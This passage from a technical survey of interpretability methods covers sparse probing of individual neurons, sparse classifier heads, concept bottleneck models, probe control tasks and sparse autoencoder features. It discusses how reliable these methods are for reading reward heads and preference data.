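Some properties have no dedicated neuron, but a single neuron can still detect them precisely. "Social security" is two tokens, and a model has to represent the pair as meaning something different from either word alone. For 21 such phrases, Gurnee and colleagues assembled 2,000 passages ending in the phrase, 4,000 with the first word followed by a different word, and 4,000 with the second word preceded by a different word. Many single neurons separated the phrase from the other passages almost perfectly.

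On a much larger body of text, the same neurons responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Across ten billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on a fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe". A researcher who read only those 20 examples would have given a confident but badly incomplete description of the neuron.

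The model can still detect the phrase "social security" by combining neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that all respond to it but otherwise respond to different things. The sum of their activations separated the phrase almost perfectly from every other word combination the researchers observed.

An idealised calculation shows why this works. Suppose there are a million possible two-word phrases, and each of the three neurons activates with strength 1 on "social security" and on 1,000 other phrases chosen at random. Then about 3,000 wrong phrases activate exactly one neuron, about three activate exactly two, and the chance that any wrong phrase activates all three is about 1 in 1,000. Only one two-word phrase can end at a given token, so activations for different phrases never add up. A threshold between two and three on the total activation therefore picks out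 "social security", even though each neuron alone also responds to 1,000 wrong phrases.

This means that, for a sparse head, it may be better to describe a group of units than each unit separately. Describing each of the three units as "social security and 1,000 other phrases" would be accurate but nearly useless, whereas their sum has a short, accurate description. People normally inspect a sparse head's units one by one, and would miss that description.

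### Which texts count as the negative examples

A probe finds whatever separates its positive examples from its negative ones, which may not be the property the researcher intended. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for politicians' names. If the negatives are other people's names, a neuron for political content in general does as well as a neuron for politicians, and if they are random tokens, a neuron for people of any kind looks almost perfect.

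Suppose one token in five is a politician's name and the rest are random tokens, 1% of which belong to other people's names. A neuron that responds to every person's name activates on all the politicians, and 96% of its activations are correct. Its F1 score is 0.98, although it doesn't distinguish politicians from singers. A better set of negatives would include both singers and phrases such as "the Democratic Party".

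One neuron appeared to detect the titles of scientific papers, with an F1 score above 0.95, but fewer than half of its activations were on titles. The rest were on section headings, which were too rare among the negative examples to affect the score. Neurons for particular kinds of athlete also responded to their sport in general, except the ice hockey neuron, which seems to respond to text about Canada.

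In preference data, the rejected responses are the negatives. If they are mostly rude and short, a coordinate that separates them from the chosen responses could represent politeness or length, and more pairs of the same kind would not show which one it represents.

Gurnee and colleagues used an early release of the Pythia models, which the developers have since updated, and nobody seems to have repeated the full study on newer model families. Later results mostly qualify its findings. In their 2026 work on hallucination neurons, Cavus and colleagues found that most selected neurons had close substitutes among the unselected ones, which supports a warning in the original study that a sparse probe may leave out important neurons because they are redundant. Gurnee and colleagues also saw little reason to expect sparsity in the hidden state itself, but *Partially canonical axes in large language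 model representations* found that readable features align modestly with the hidden state's coordinates.

### Replacing a classifier's last layer

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, studied something closer to a reward head. They refitted only the last linear layer of trained classifiers, using the elastic net. They then chose the sparsest of the resulting heads whose validation accuracy was within 5% of the best. In an image classifier with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, about 20 features per class were enough for good accuracy.

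For text, they used versions of BERT that classify film reviews as positive or negative and online comments as toxic, obscene or insulting. They measured each head's accuracy in full, and again with only its five largest weights. For the dense heads, the table also gives the accuracy of the remaining weights by themselves:

| Task | Dense, all weights | Dense, largest five | Dense, the others | Sparse, all weights | Sparse, largest five |
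|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 91.5% | 53.1% | 91.3% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Toxic | 83.3% | 55.4% | 57.9% | 82.5% | 82.3% |
| Obscene | 80.4% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 77.3% | 72.4% |
| Insult | 72.7% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 77.1% | 75.8% |

The five largest weights account for nearly all of a sparse head's accuracy but are a poor summary of a dense head. The sentiment row also shows that the features are redundant, because five of them are enough to classify reviews well, but removing the dense head's top five lowers its accuracy by only 0.2 points.

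Some of the failures may be due to an unadjusted threshold. For obscene comments, neither part of the dense head beats 50%, although together they reach 80%. An accuracy of exactly 50% suggests that the truncated head gives every comment the same label, which could happen if removing weights shifts all the scores to one side of the threshold. The top five features may therefore contain more information than the table suggests.

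The classifiers had also learned these tasks before Wong and colleagues replaced the last layer, and that training may have concentrated the relevant information in a few features. A general-purpose language model has not been trained this way on preferences, so a reward head on the frozen model may need many more units to predict equally well.

Wong and colleagues described the features using LIME, which estimates which words in a text drive a given output. An earlier team had modified a toxicity classifier so that it would stop treating mentions of identity groups as signs of toxicity. In the sparse head for this modified classifier, identity words made up 43% of the words associated with features for *non*-toxic comments. Wong and colleagues tested this finding by adding "christianity" to the end of toxic comments that the classifier had labelled correctly. The sparse version changed its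 label to non-toxic for 74.4% of these comments, and the original dense version did so for 62.2%.

Inspecting the sparse head therefore led to a correct prediction about the dense one, which is how one hopes to use a sparse reward head. The size of the effect is harder to judge. In the three printed examples, the toxicity score falls from just above the cutoff of 0.5 (0.51 or 0.52) to between 0.45 and 0.49. If many comments start that close to the cutoff, a small shift is enough to change their labels, so the rate of label changes for a neutral word would be a useful comparison.

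### Can people foresee the output?

Wong and colleagues also ran the second test, on images. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw pictures representing five randomly chosen features that the head used for some class, along with the features' weights but not the name of the class. From three photographs, they picked the one that best matched the class. The right answer was the photograph that the model gave the highest probability of belonging to that class.

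Across 1,000 tasks per head, workers answered correctly 63.0% of the time for the sparse head and 35.6% for the dense one, while guessing would give 33.3%. Workers would match the sparse head's result if they knew the answer in 45% of the tasks and guessed in the rest. For the dense head, they would need to know the answer in only 3%.

This is good evidence that sparsity helps people predict what a head will do. But it doesn't show that the sparse head's features are individually more meaningful, because five features account for much more of a sparse head's decision than of a dense head's. The workers could have understood both sets of features equally well and still done worse on the dense head. There was no equivalent experiment for the text classifiers.

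The same design would suit a reward head. Participants would see descriptions of five selected units with their weights, then guess which of two responses the head scores higher. The pairs should include some where the head gives the higher score to the response the human rater ranked lower. Otherwise participants could do well by picking the response they prefer, without using the descriptions.

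### Naming the units in advance

One can also build units that have names from the start, instead of looking for descriptions afterwards. A concept bottleneck model contains a layer in which each unit is supposed to represent one named concept, and a linear head makes the decision from those units. Early versions required people to label the concepts in every training example.

Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, removed that requirement for images:

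1. They asked the language model GPT-3 to list features that help to recognise each class, and filtered out concepts that were too long, duplicated or too similar to a class name.
2. They trained one linear unit per concept on the backbone's features, so that its activation would follow the judgement of CLIP, a model that scores how well a phrase fits an image.
3. They dropped units that still followed CLIP's judgement poorly on validation data.
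4. They fitted a sparse head on the remaining units with the elastic net, keeping 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class.

Using named concepts need not reduce accuracy much. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a sparse head on the named concepts was 72.0% accurate, compared with 74.4% for an equally sparse head on the original features and 76.1% for the original dense head. On three of the other four datasets, the head on named concepts was more accurate than an equally sparse head on the original features.

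To test whether the names were correct, Oikarinen and colleagues showed Mechanical Turk workers the ten images that most activated each of 4,505 units and asked whether the unit's name matched them. The average rating was 3.91 out of 5, and 76% of the ratings were "agree" or "strongly agree". Units from the original network, which an automatic method had named afterwards, averaged 3.65. When four of the researchers rated a sample without knowing which model each unit came from, they gave lower scores, 3.66 and 3.30, but the difference between the two models was similar.

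The named units are better, but not by much, and about one rating in seven disagreed with the name. Because the workers saw only the ten strongest images, the ratings don't measure recall or show what moderate activations mean. The "Schönhe" neuron would have scored well on this test if its name had described its German fragment.

In another experiment, workers compared explanations of single decisions, each listing the five concepts that contributed most. They preferred the named concepts to those of a standard network about 65% of the time. Whether the head was sparse made little difference, contrary to what Oikarinen and colleagues expected. They suggest this is because the sparse and dense heads often had similar top-five lists. The workers could not see that those five concepts explained 60–70% of a sparse decision but only a few percent of a dense one. An explanation can therefore look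 reasonable while leaving out nearly everything that determined the output.

Naming the units doesn't make the selection stable either. When Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the procedure with a newly generated list of concepts, accuracy stayed at 71.9%, but the head could use quite different concepts and weights for the same image. Because all of these concepts seemed relevant, any one list looks more definitive than it is.

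Language versions of the idea differ mainly in who names the concepts and who labels the texts with them. *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) converts a text into a hidden vector, then into concepts, and finally into a label. For a restaurant review, one concept might be the food, which the review could praise, criticize or not mention. Text Bottleneck Models have GPT-4 label the concepts, and fit a linear predictor to its answers. According to *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024), the repeated queries to GPT-4 restricted that method to about 250 texts per dataset. The 2024 paper's own method avoids these queries and can also generate text. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) notes that many of these methods still rely on a fixed list of concepts, often proposed by a language model.

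In these models, a unit's name is only as accurate as the labels it is based on. If GPT-4 applies "sarcastic" more freely than people do, the unit represents sarcasm as GPT-4 labels it. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025), which builds a concept model for hate speech, argues that concepts in earlier work mix topics, targets and styles and have no standard format. It uses single adjectives instead, which are easier for a language model to apply and for a person to check.

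A fixed list of concepts also limits what a reward head can reveal, because concepts chosen in advance are unlikely to expose a preference nobody expected. Suppose the concepts are "accurate", "polite" and "detailed", but raters in fact favour bulleted lists. If responses with bullets also tend to be detailed, the head will give "detailed" a positive weight, and its weights will look like a sensible account of human preferences.

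### Can the probe learn the task by itself?

Another objection to any probe is that a powerful enough classifier may be accurate because of what it learned from the labels, not because of how the model organises information. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this. Their main task was to predict parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, a 2018 language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and used it for every occurrence, so "cat" might always count as a verb. No general rule predicts these labels, so the probe has to memorise them word by word.

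They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The small neural network is barely more accurate than the linear probe on the real task, but far better at memorising. This supports using simple probes. Gurnee and colleagues argue that sparse probes are even safer because they have little capacity.

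Choosing which neurons a probe uses is also a way of fitting the labels. The largest model that Gurnee and colleagues studied has 524,288 (2¹⁹) neurons. Suppose a probe for politicians uses only one of them, and the neurons behave like independent coin flips on 20 names. Each neuron then has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance of matching all 20 labels, so the expected number of perfect matches is 0.5, and the chance of finding at least one is about 39%. Testing on new names would expose such a lucky match, but testing on new sentences about the same people might not. Gurnee and colleagues limited each name to three appearances to reduce the influence of individuals.

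Low selectivity is also hard to interpret because good performance on a control task may reflect the representation as well as the probe. A probe can learn random word labels from any representation that records which word is present, as nearly all do. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that replaces the separate classifier with a prompt to the language model. The method scored 74.5% on a control task of this kind, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task, although it ranked as the method least able to learn a task by itself in the paper's other tests.

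*Understanding AI from the Inside* takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property, but Hewitt and Liang's own results are a reason for some caution. They also passed ELMo's word vectors through an *untrained* network, and a linear probe on the output reached 96.3% accuracy with a selectivity of 20.6. The word vectors were trained, so the probe had real information to use, but the layers above them had learned nothing.

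A control task for preferences has to involve something the head could use instead of quality. A control in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) suggests how to build one. The paper uses probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Success depends partly on where in the reasoning the state comes from, so one control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.26–0.28 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

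For a reward head, length could replace position. One would group the response pairs by difference in length, then shuffle within each group whether the longer response won. A head trained on the shuffled labels could still learn how often the longer response wins, but nothing else about the raters' choices. Subtracting its accuracy on real, unseen choices from the normal head's would show how much the normal head uses beyond length.

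### Good predictions from badly ranked units

Even without memorisation, a probe's accuracy can give a false impression of the units it uses. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, point out that studies often use the same classifier to rank neurons and to test the ranking, so a strong classifier can make a bad ranking look good.

They separated the two by pairing different rankings with different classifiers. Their units were the 768 coordinates of hidden states in multilingual BERT, so the setup resembles a frozen reward head more than a setup using MLP neurons would. They ranked the coordinates by the weights of a linear probe, by how much each one helped a classifier that assumes normal distributions (the Gaussian classifier), and by mean difference. They also reversed each ranking and added a random one. The tasks were to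 predict grammatical properties such as tense and gender in nine languages.

In slightly less than half of the 156 combinations of language, property and layer, good rankings beat random ones and random ones beat reversed ones, regardless of the classifier. In the others, the choice of classifier could matter more than the ranking. Sometimes the Gaussian classifier did better with the worst coordinates first than the linear probe did with its own best ones. The Gaussian classifier also had lower selectivity, so memorisation probably explains some of its success. For small sets of coordinates, the linear probe was more accurate with the Gaussian ranking than with its own, which is evidence against assuming that the coordinates with the largest weights are the most informative.

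Gurnee and colleagues designed their study partly in response. They fit the same classifier after every selection method so that the methods can be compared, and their optimal search does not rely on a ranking to choose among the 50 neurons it considers. An ℓ1 reward head needs a similar check, because it selects coordinates and weights them in one step. The check is to fit the same ℓ2 head separately to its 92 coordinates, to the 92 with the largest mean differences, and to 92 random ones.

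Antverg and Belinkov's other criticism is that a probe finds information that is present, whether or not the model uses it. They therefore changed the top-ranked coordinates and let the remaining layers predict a word. Setting coordinates to zero, the usual method, did almost nothing. In the second layer, they could remove about 400 of the 768 before the predictions changed. Moving coordinates towards their average value for the opposite property worked much better. For Spanish gender, they changed 50 coordinates in the second layer:

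| Change to the 50 coordinates | Wrong word predicted | Right word, but with the other gender |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 1% | 0% |
| Moved towards the other gender's average | 49% | 37% |

A researcher who tried only the first method would have concluded that the model ignores these coordinates.

Mean difference usually predicted less accurately than the other two rankings, but in most cases it was the best at finding coordinates whose change had the intended effect. In the last layer, for example, changing 80 coordinates from its ranking switched Spanish words between singular and plural in 40% of cases, while changing 150 from the linear probe's ranking did so in 23%. For English tense, the linear probe's ranking did slightly better, though with more coordinates. The Gaussian ranking, whose classifier was generally the most accurate, was usually the worst at finding such coordinates.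 For preference data, the mean-difference ranking requires only the average of h⁺ − h⁻ over the training pairs, which also determines which coordinates enter an ℓ1 head first when the penalty is strong.

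## Sparse probes on autoencoder features

The neurons and coordinates in those studies are the model's own units, but researchers can also learn new units from its activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. If those directions match the directions in which the model stores its features, a sparse head can select the features instead of coordinates that mix them.

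### How an SAE rewrites a hidden state

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, give the standard equations. For a hidden state h, the encoder computes a list of feature activations f, and the decoder turns f back into an approximation of h:

f = σ(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc)

ĥ = b_dec + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m

The vectors d₁ to d_m are the dictionary directions, and m is usually several times the number of coordinates of h. The function σ sets negative or small values to zero. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λS(f), where S(f) is a penalty on activity, such as the sum of the activations. TopK SAEs drop this penalty and keep only the k largest activations.

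In the earlier example, politeness, humour and food are stored in two coordinates along directions 120 degrees apart. Suppose the dictionary contains exactly these directions, and the encoder takes the inner product of h with each one and sets negative results to zero. Then f is (0, 1, 0) for a text that is only humorous and (0.5, 0.5, 0) for one that is both polite and humorous. In the second case, the SAE activates the right two features, although its reconstruction is only half as long as h.

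This seems to solve the problem of axes. If we rotate all the hidden states and the SAE's matrices with them, the feature activations, reconstruction error and sparsity penalty stay the same. An ℓ1 head on f therefore doesn't depend on the choice of axes for the hidden states, but it does depend on the dictionary, which is the product of a training run.

### Sparse activations and sparse weights

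An SAE makes activations sparse, so few features are active on a given text, but a head trained on those features can still give most of them nonzero weights. An ℓ1 penalty on the head makes its weights sparse, whether or not the activations are, so few features can affect the score of any text.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) uses SAEs with up to a million features. One has about 131,000, of which 114 are active on average. A dense head on these features has about 131,000 weights, far too many to read, but its score for one text is a sum of about 114 terms, so one could explain each decision without being able to summarise the head.

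A head with 16 non-zero weights is easy to summarise, but its features may be inactive on many texts. If each feature is active on 5% of texts, independently of the others, then 44% of texts activate none of them and all get the same score. In about a fifth of pairs, neither text would activate any feature, so a preference head would score them equally. A head on 92 ordinary coordinates doesn't have this problem, because a coordinate is almost never exactly zero.

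### Are activations sparse sums?

SAEs assume that an activation is approximately a sum of a few feature directions. In *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) tested this assumption by fitting a dictionary and estimating how many features a typical activation needs. Counting the non-zero coefficients overestimates the number, because many of them are tiny. One of their alternatives divides the average sum of the coefficients by the average largest coefficient. If every activation had coefficients of 2, 2 and 1, the result would be 2.5 features. Their preferred measure, the normalised loss, also penalises reconstruction error.

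On synthetic data, both measures were close to the true number of active features up to about 20, and then levelled off. The normalised loss was much lower for the token embeddings of several small language models than for random normal data. All the layers of four small BERT models also looked sparse. The embedding layer was the sparsest, and the last layers were sparser than the middle ones. That is mildly encouraging for reward heads, which read the last layer. But random normal data is a weak control, and a good sparse approximation doesn't show that the model uses those directions.

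The assumption holds less well for larger models. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on models with up to 70 billion parameters. With 64 active features, the SAEs they measured left 12–33% of the variance unexplained, excluding one dominant direction that they treat separately. That unexplained variance could contain information that a probe needs.

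### A test on 113 tasks

Kantamneni and colleagues reasoned that if SAE features are meaningful, probes on them should do especially well when a dense probe is hard to learn. They collected 113 binary classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether one sentence follows logically from another, and whether a person or a chatbot wrote a text. They mainly used Gemma-2-9B, with SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google.

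For each task, they ranked SAE features by mean difference on the training data, kept the top 16 or 128, and fitted an ℓ1-penalised logistic regression on them. The baselines were ℓ2-penalised logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network, all using the raw activations. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

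The comparison simulates choosing a method for a new task. The researchers first picked the baseline with the best AUC on validation data and recorded its AUC on test data. They then added the SAE probes to the candidates and repeated the selection and test. The change in test AUC measures how much the SAE probes help someone who already has the baselines.

With plenty of data and balanced classes, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUC fell slightly. An extra option can do harm because a probe may look best on the validation data by luck. That isn't the whole explanation, though, since the best SAE probes also did worse than the best baselines in a direct comparison. The four difficult settings did not reverse the result:

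| Setting | Effect of adding SAE probes | Further detail |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | No consistent gain | With very few examples, most methods were perfect on validation data, and the tie-break rule favoured SAE probes |
| Class imbalance | No consistent gain | The procedure picked SAE probes more often at extreme ratios |
| Label noise | No consistent gain | The amount of noise had little effect on which method won |
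| Shifted inputs | No consistent gain | Some features that were nearly perfect on the original inputs failed on the new ones |

A replication on Llama-3.1-8B gave the same answer for standard conditions and the first three difficult settings.

Both kinds of sparsity made the probes perform worse. Probes improved on almost every task as they used more features, and also when the SAE allowed more features to be active at once. The width of the dictionary hardly affected their performance.

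These results are strong evidence that 16 or 128 SAE features don't beat a dense head on the whole hidden state. The baselines could use every coordinate of the hidden state, so the results don't show whether 16 SAE features beat 16 coordinates. That comparison matters more to someone who has already decided to use a sparse head.

### Why other studies found an advantage

Earlier work at Anthropic found a small advantage for SAE probes that used each feature's maximum activation over all the tokens in a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 of their tasks, the share of tasks on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the baseline still used only the last token. When they added a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to and averages over them, the share fell to 8.7%.

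The Anthropic study also pooled its baseline, by taking the maximum of each coordinate over the tokens. This is a poor way to pool raw activations, because a coordinate that is an arbitrary mixture of features is hard to interpret and its maximum has no particular meaning. An SAE feature is zero unless something activates it, so its maximum shows whether the thing that activates it occurred anywhere in the text.

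The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) argues that the positive and negative findings do not necessarily conflict, because the studies pool tokens, select features and build baselines differently. It recommends varying these choices one at a time on the same model and data.

Later tests have mostly agreed with the negative result. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) trained logistic probes on eight text datasets, and probes on SAE features and on raw activations both averaged 92.21% accuracy. Solving for each text's sparse coefficients separately, instead of using an encoder, raised the average to 92.38%, but the gain was about as large as the reported uncertainty. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind also reported a negative result for SAEs at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike the training data.

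### Features that fail on new inputs

One of the 113 tasks was to recognise the phrase "living room". A single SAE feature, described as "mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments", had an AUC of 0.99 on the original English texts. When the texts were translated into French, its AUC fell to 0.64. The feature was most active on the English phrase and inactive on the French one, so its description should have included the language.

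The preprint of the study reports an attempt to use descriptions to make probes more robust. GPT-4o described eight features for each task, and another language model, o1, ranked them by relevance. Kantamneni and colleagues then removed features from the bottom of the ranking. Going from eight features to one raised the AUC on shifted inputs by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for a task about whether a sentence answers a question. It lowered the AUC by 0.077 for recognising politicians. (The text prints "increases" for this third task, but its explanation, that the task needs all eight features, only makes sense for a fall.)

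Three tasks are too few to establish much, and the gains are small compared with the loss from translation. The ranking was also imperfect, so removing features that look irrelevant can remove useful ones. For "living room", o1 ranked a feature described as laboratory equipment last, but that feature had the highest AUC of the eight on the French texts, at 0.648. Either its description was wrong or the feature detected some quirk of the test set.

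### Splitting and absorption

SAEs are trained to reconstruct hidden states with sparse activations, which can also make a feature miss cases that its description covers. Suppose a model represents dogs along (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) for golden retrievers, so a text about a golden retriever has the hidden state (1, 1). A dictionary with one entry for each direction needs both to reconstruct this state, with activations of 1 and 1. A dictionary with the entries (1, 0) for dogs and (0.71, 0.71) for golden retrievers needs only the second, with an activation of 1.41, so its dog feature is inactive on this text.

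The second dictionary is better by either measure of sparsity, with one active feature instead of two and a total activation of 1.41 instead of 2. But its "dog" feature no longer activates on golden retrievers. Researchers call this absorption, because the specific feature has absorbed part of the general one. Anyone who reads the texts that activate the "dog" feature will see only dogs and conclude that the description is right, because the missing retrievers show up only in a test of recall.

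Feature splitting is a related problem. In a larger dictionary, separate features for retrievers, terriers and poodles may replace a single feature for dogs. A sparse head must then select all of them to detect dogs.

Both problems affect what we can conclude from the number of features a head selects. In the example, a dense head with the weights (1, 0) detects every dog. If the dictionary has absorbed 20 breeds, a head on SAE features needs 21 non-zero weights to do the same. The number of selected features therefore depends partly on the dictionary, and a property that requires many SAE features can be a single direction in the hidden state.

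### When the true features are known

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so it is hard to measure how often these problems occur. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore built synthetic activations from 16,384 known feature directions in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Many of the features form hierarchies, where a more specific feature can be active only if its parent is, and some are correlated. Apart from a constant offset, every activation is a sparse sum of these directions, which is the kind of data SAEs are designed for.

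They trained several types of SAE with 4,096 features, matched each SAE feature to the true feature with the most similar direction, and measured how well the activity of one predicted the activity of the other. The best type was the Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested parts of its dictionary to reconstruct the activations on their own. This encourages it to keep general features alongside specific ones. Its mean F1 was about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for logistic regression on the raw synthetic activations, measured on the 4,096 most frequent true features.

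The SAE's score of 0.88 is for single features, which were learned without labels and count as active whenever they are above zero. The logistic regression that scored 0.974 was trained with labels on all 768 coordinates, so the gap between the scores is not a comparison of two probes. A probe on several SAE features could correct some of the errors of a single one, so it might score higher than 0.88.

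The benchmark shows that a single SAE feature can be an unreliable detector even when the model's features really are directions. With precision and recall both at 0.88, 12% of a feature's activations would be false alarms, and it would miss 12% of the true cases. Allowing more features to be active raised recall but lowered precision. Part of the problem is that a dictionary with 4,096 entries can't represent 16,384 features separately, so some entries end up as mixtures of features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider this shortage of entries realistic, since language models probably have more features than any SAE trained on them.

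### Dictionaries from different seeds

Even a head that selects the same features every time depends on chance if those features depend on the SAE's random seed. Delisle and Tan count a feature as shared if a dictionary trained on the same model from a different seed contains a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. Matches this close can't be due to chance, since two random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

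Delisle and Tan report that Paulo and Belrose found in 2025 that only about 30% of features were shared between SAEs for Llama-3-8B. Delisle and Tan's own SAEs shared 47–63% of features in five models. Of the 50 features whose removal most damaged the model's predictions, only 5–11% were shared, although one would expect the most important features to be the most reproducible.

Delisle and Tan trace this to massive activations, which are extreme values in a few coordinates at a few tokens, of the kind that outlier coordinates show. In the middle layers, they can put 70–99.9% of the variance along a single direction. An SAE can reconstruct that direction in many ways. Suppose the dominant part of an activation is (6, 0, 0). One dictionary might write it as

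5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 5 × (0.6, −0.8, 0),

and another as

5 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) + 5 × (0.6, 0, −0.8).

Both are exact, but each direction in the first has a similarity of only 0.36 to those in the second. Such features look so important because removing one of the two terms also leaves the other's sideways part uncancelled, which here causes an error of 4 in a coordinate that should be zero.

The ℓ1 penalty discourages these arrangements because the total activation is 10 in both cases, compared with 6 for a single feature along (1, 0, 0). A TopK SAE limits how many features are active but not how strongly they activate, so its training objective does not favor the single feature. When Delisle and Tan added an ℓ1 penalty to a TopK SAE for GPT-2, the shared proportion of the top 50 rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction error each changed by less than 1%.

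Removing the dominant direction before training the SAE and adding it back afterwards raised sharing among the top 50 features from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. Across the whole dictionary, though, sharing stayed between 44% and 68%, so massive activations explain the instability at the top of the ranking but not why so many ordinary features do not recur.

Removing the dominant direction had little effect on probe accuracy. Delisle and Tan selected 20 features for each of four classification tasks and compared probes on the standard and modified dictionaries. Average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point in every model, and individual results ranged from 2.44 points worse to 3.13 points better. Probe accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the dictionary's most important features would reappear in a dictionary trained with a new seed. One possible reason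 is that the unstable features make up only about 1% of the dictionary, and probes may rarely need them.

Massive activations probably don't explain the results of Kantamneni and colleagues either. In Gemma-2-9B, 92% of the top 50 features were shared without any correction. The problem may also be smaller for reward heads, because in the last layer of Pythia-1.4B the dominant direction accounted for only 11% of the variance and 96% of the top 50 features were shared.

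The instability of ordinary features is harder to dismiss. If around half of a dictionary's features have no close match in another dictionary, a resampling test for a head on SAE features should vary the SAE's seed as well as the training pairs. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) sensibly evaluates its dictionaries on both agreement between seeds and the 113 probing tasks.

### Is readability worth some accuracy?

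Defenders of SAE probes can accept most of these results. A slightly less accurate probe may be worth having if people can interpret its inputs, and accuracy was never the main purpose of SAEs. In a discussion of the DeepMind results, Sam Marks denies that sparse probing tests whether SAEs represent concepts crisply or completely, and argues that even a perfect decomposition into understandable features might not do well on such tests. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly concede that the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage.

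Some of their own findings support the defence. One task used CoLA, a standard set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A single SAE feature often classified sentences as ungrammatical when their label was "grammatical", and many of these, such as "He will can go", were clearly wrong. Three language models then labelled 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority label differed from the original for 25% of them. A probe with one input has little capacity to learn a dataset's mistakes, and on the sentences where the labels differed, the single feature did better than a probe with 128 features, which did considerably better than logistic regression on the raw activations.

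Ordinary logistic regression also revealed the bad labels when the researchers looked at the sentences where its predictions differed most from the labels. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a post about the study, Kantamneni and Engels say that such problems were still considerably easier to find with SAEs, because public tools exist for browsing their features. They add that a dense probe might hide a flaw that was only the second or third most relevant feature, whereas an SAE probe would list it separately.

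The defence depends on the descriptions being right, and several were wrong. The best feature for recognising places in Italy had an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another feature separated the classes almost perfectly in four datasets, three of them about news topics. Its description mentioned mathematical and programming notation, but the researchers concluded that it was detecting the length of the text. A person who trusted the description would have missed this flaw in the data, that text length differed between the classes.

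Delisle and Tan measured the quality of descriptions more systematically. They had one language model describe a feature and another use the description to predict where the feature would be active. For the 100 most important features in Pythia-1.4B, the predictions from one pair of models had an AUC of 0.551, barely better than guessing. The AUC rose to 0.732 after they removed the dominant direction. Removing it improved the scores in most of the models they tested but lowered them in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

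A fairer test of the defence would measure what people can do with a probe's inputs. Kantamneni and Engels suggest a benchmark in which researchers must do a lot of interpretability work in a short time, which might favour SAEs. For example, one could plant a flaw in each of several datasets and compare how often people find it within an hour with an SAE probe and with a dense probe.

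## What selected features show about preference data

Readable features are an obvious tool for studying preference datasets, because the datasets' developers rarely know everything that separates the chosen responses from the rejected ones. But a selected feature could be evidence about what the raters value, what the dataset records, or what a reward model computes, and these can differ.

Suppose a rater wants accurate medical advice but can't check it, so she picks the answer that cites a study. The dataset records only that she chose the answer with the citation. A reward model trained on thousands of such choices might reward citations, including invented ones, or something that tends to accompany them, such as length. Even if a sparse head selected a citation feature in every resample, and responses with citations did win more often in this dataset, it would be wrong to conclude that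 she cares about citations rather than accuracy.

It is also unclear whether language models accurately learn the preferences in their feedback data, according to *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* therefore searches a 7-billion-parameter reward model for the features that raise or lower its output. Describing the data is a separate task that doesn't require a reward model.

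### From response pairs to named concepts

*Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, a 2025 workshop paper, reports a striking result for six preference datasets. Just 5 to 10 concepts account for much of the preference signal that is predictable from text embeddings, which are vectors that represent a text's content. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What’s In My Human Feedback?*, develop the method in full and apply it to seven datasets:

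1. They embed each response as a vector of 1,536 numbers and subtract one response's vector from the other's.
2. They train a separate SAE on these differences for each dataset. Its dictionary has only 32 features, about four of which are active on a typical pair. Activations can be negative, so the sign shows which response has more of the feature.
3. A language model reads five pairs on which a feature is strongly active and describes how the responses differ. It writes five candidate descriptions this way, and a second language model tests each candidate on 300 other pairs.
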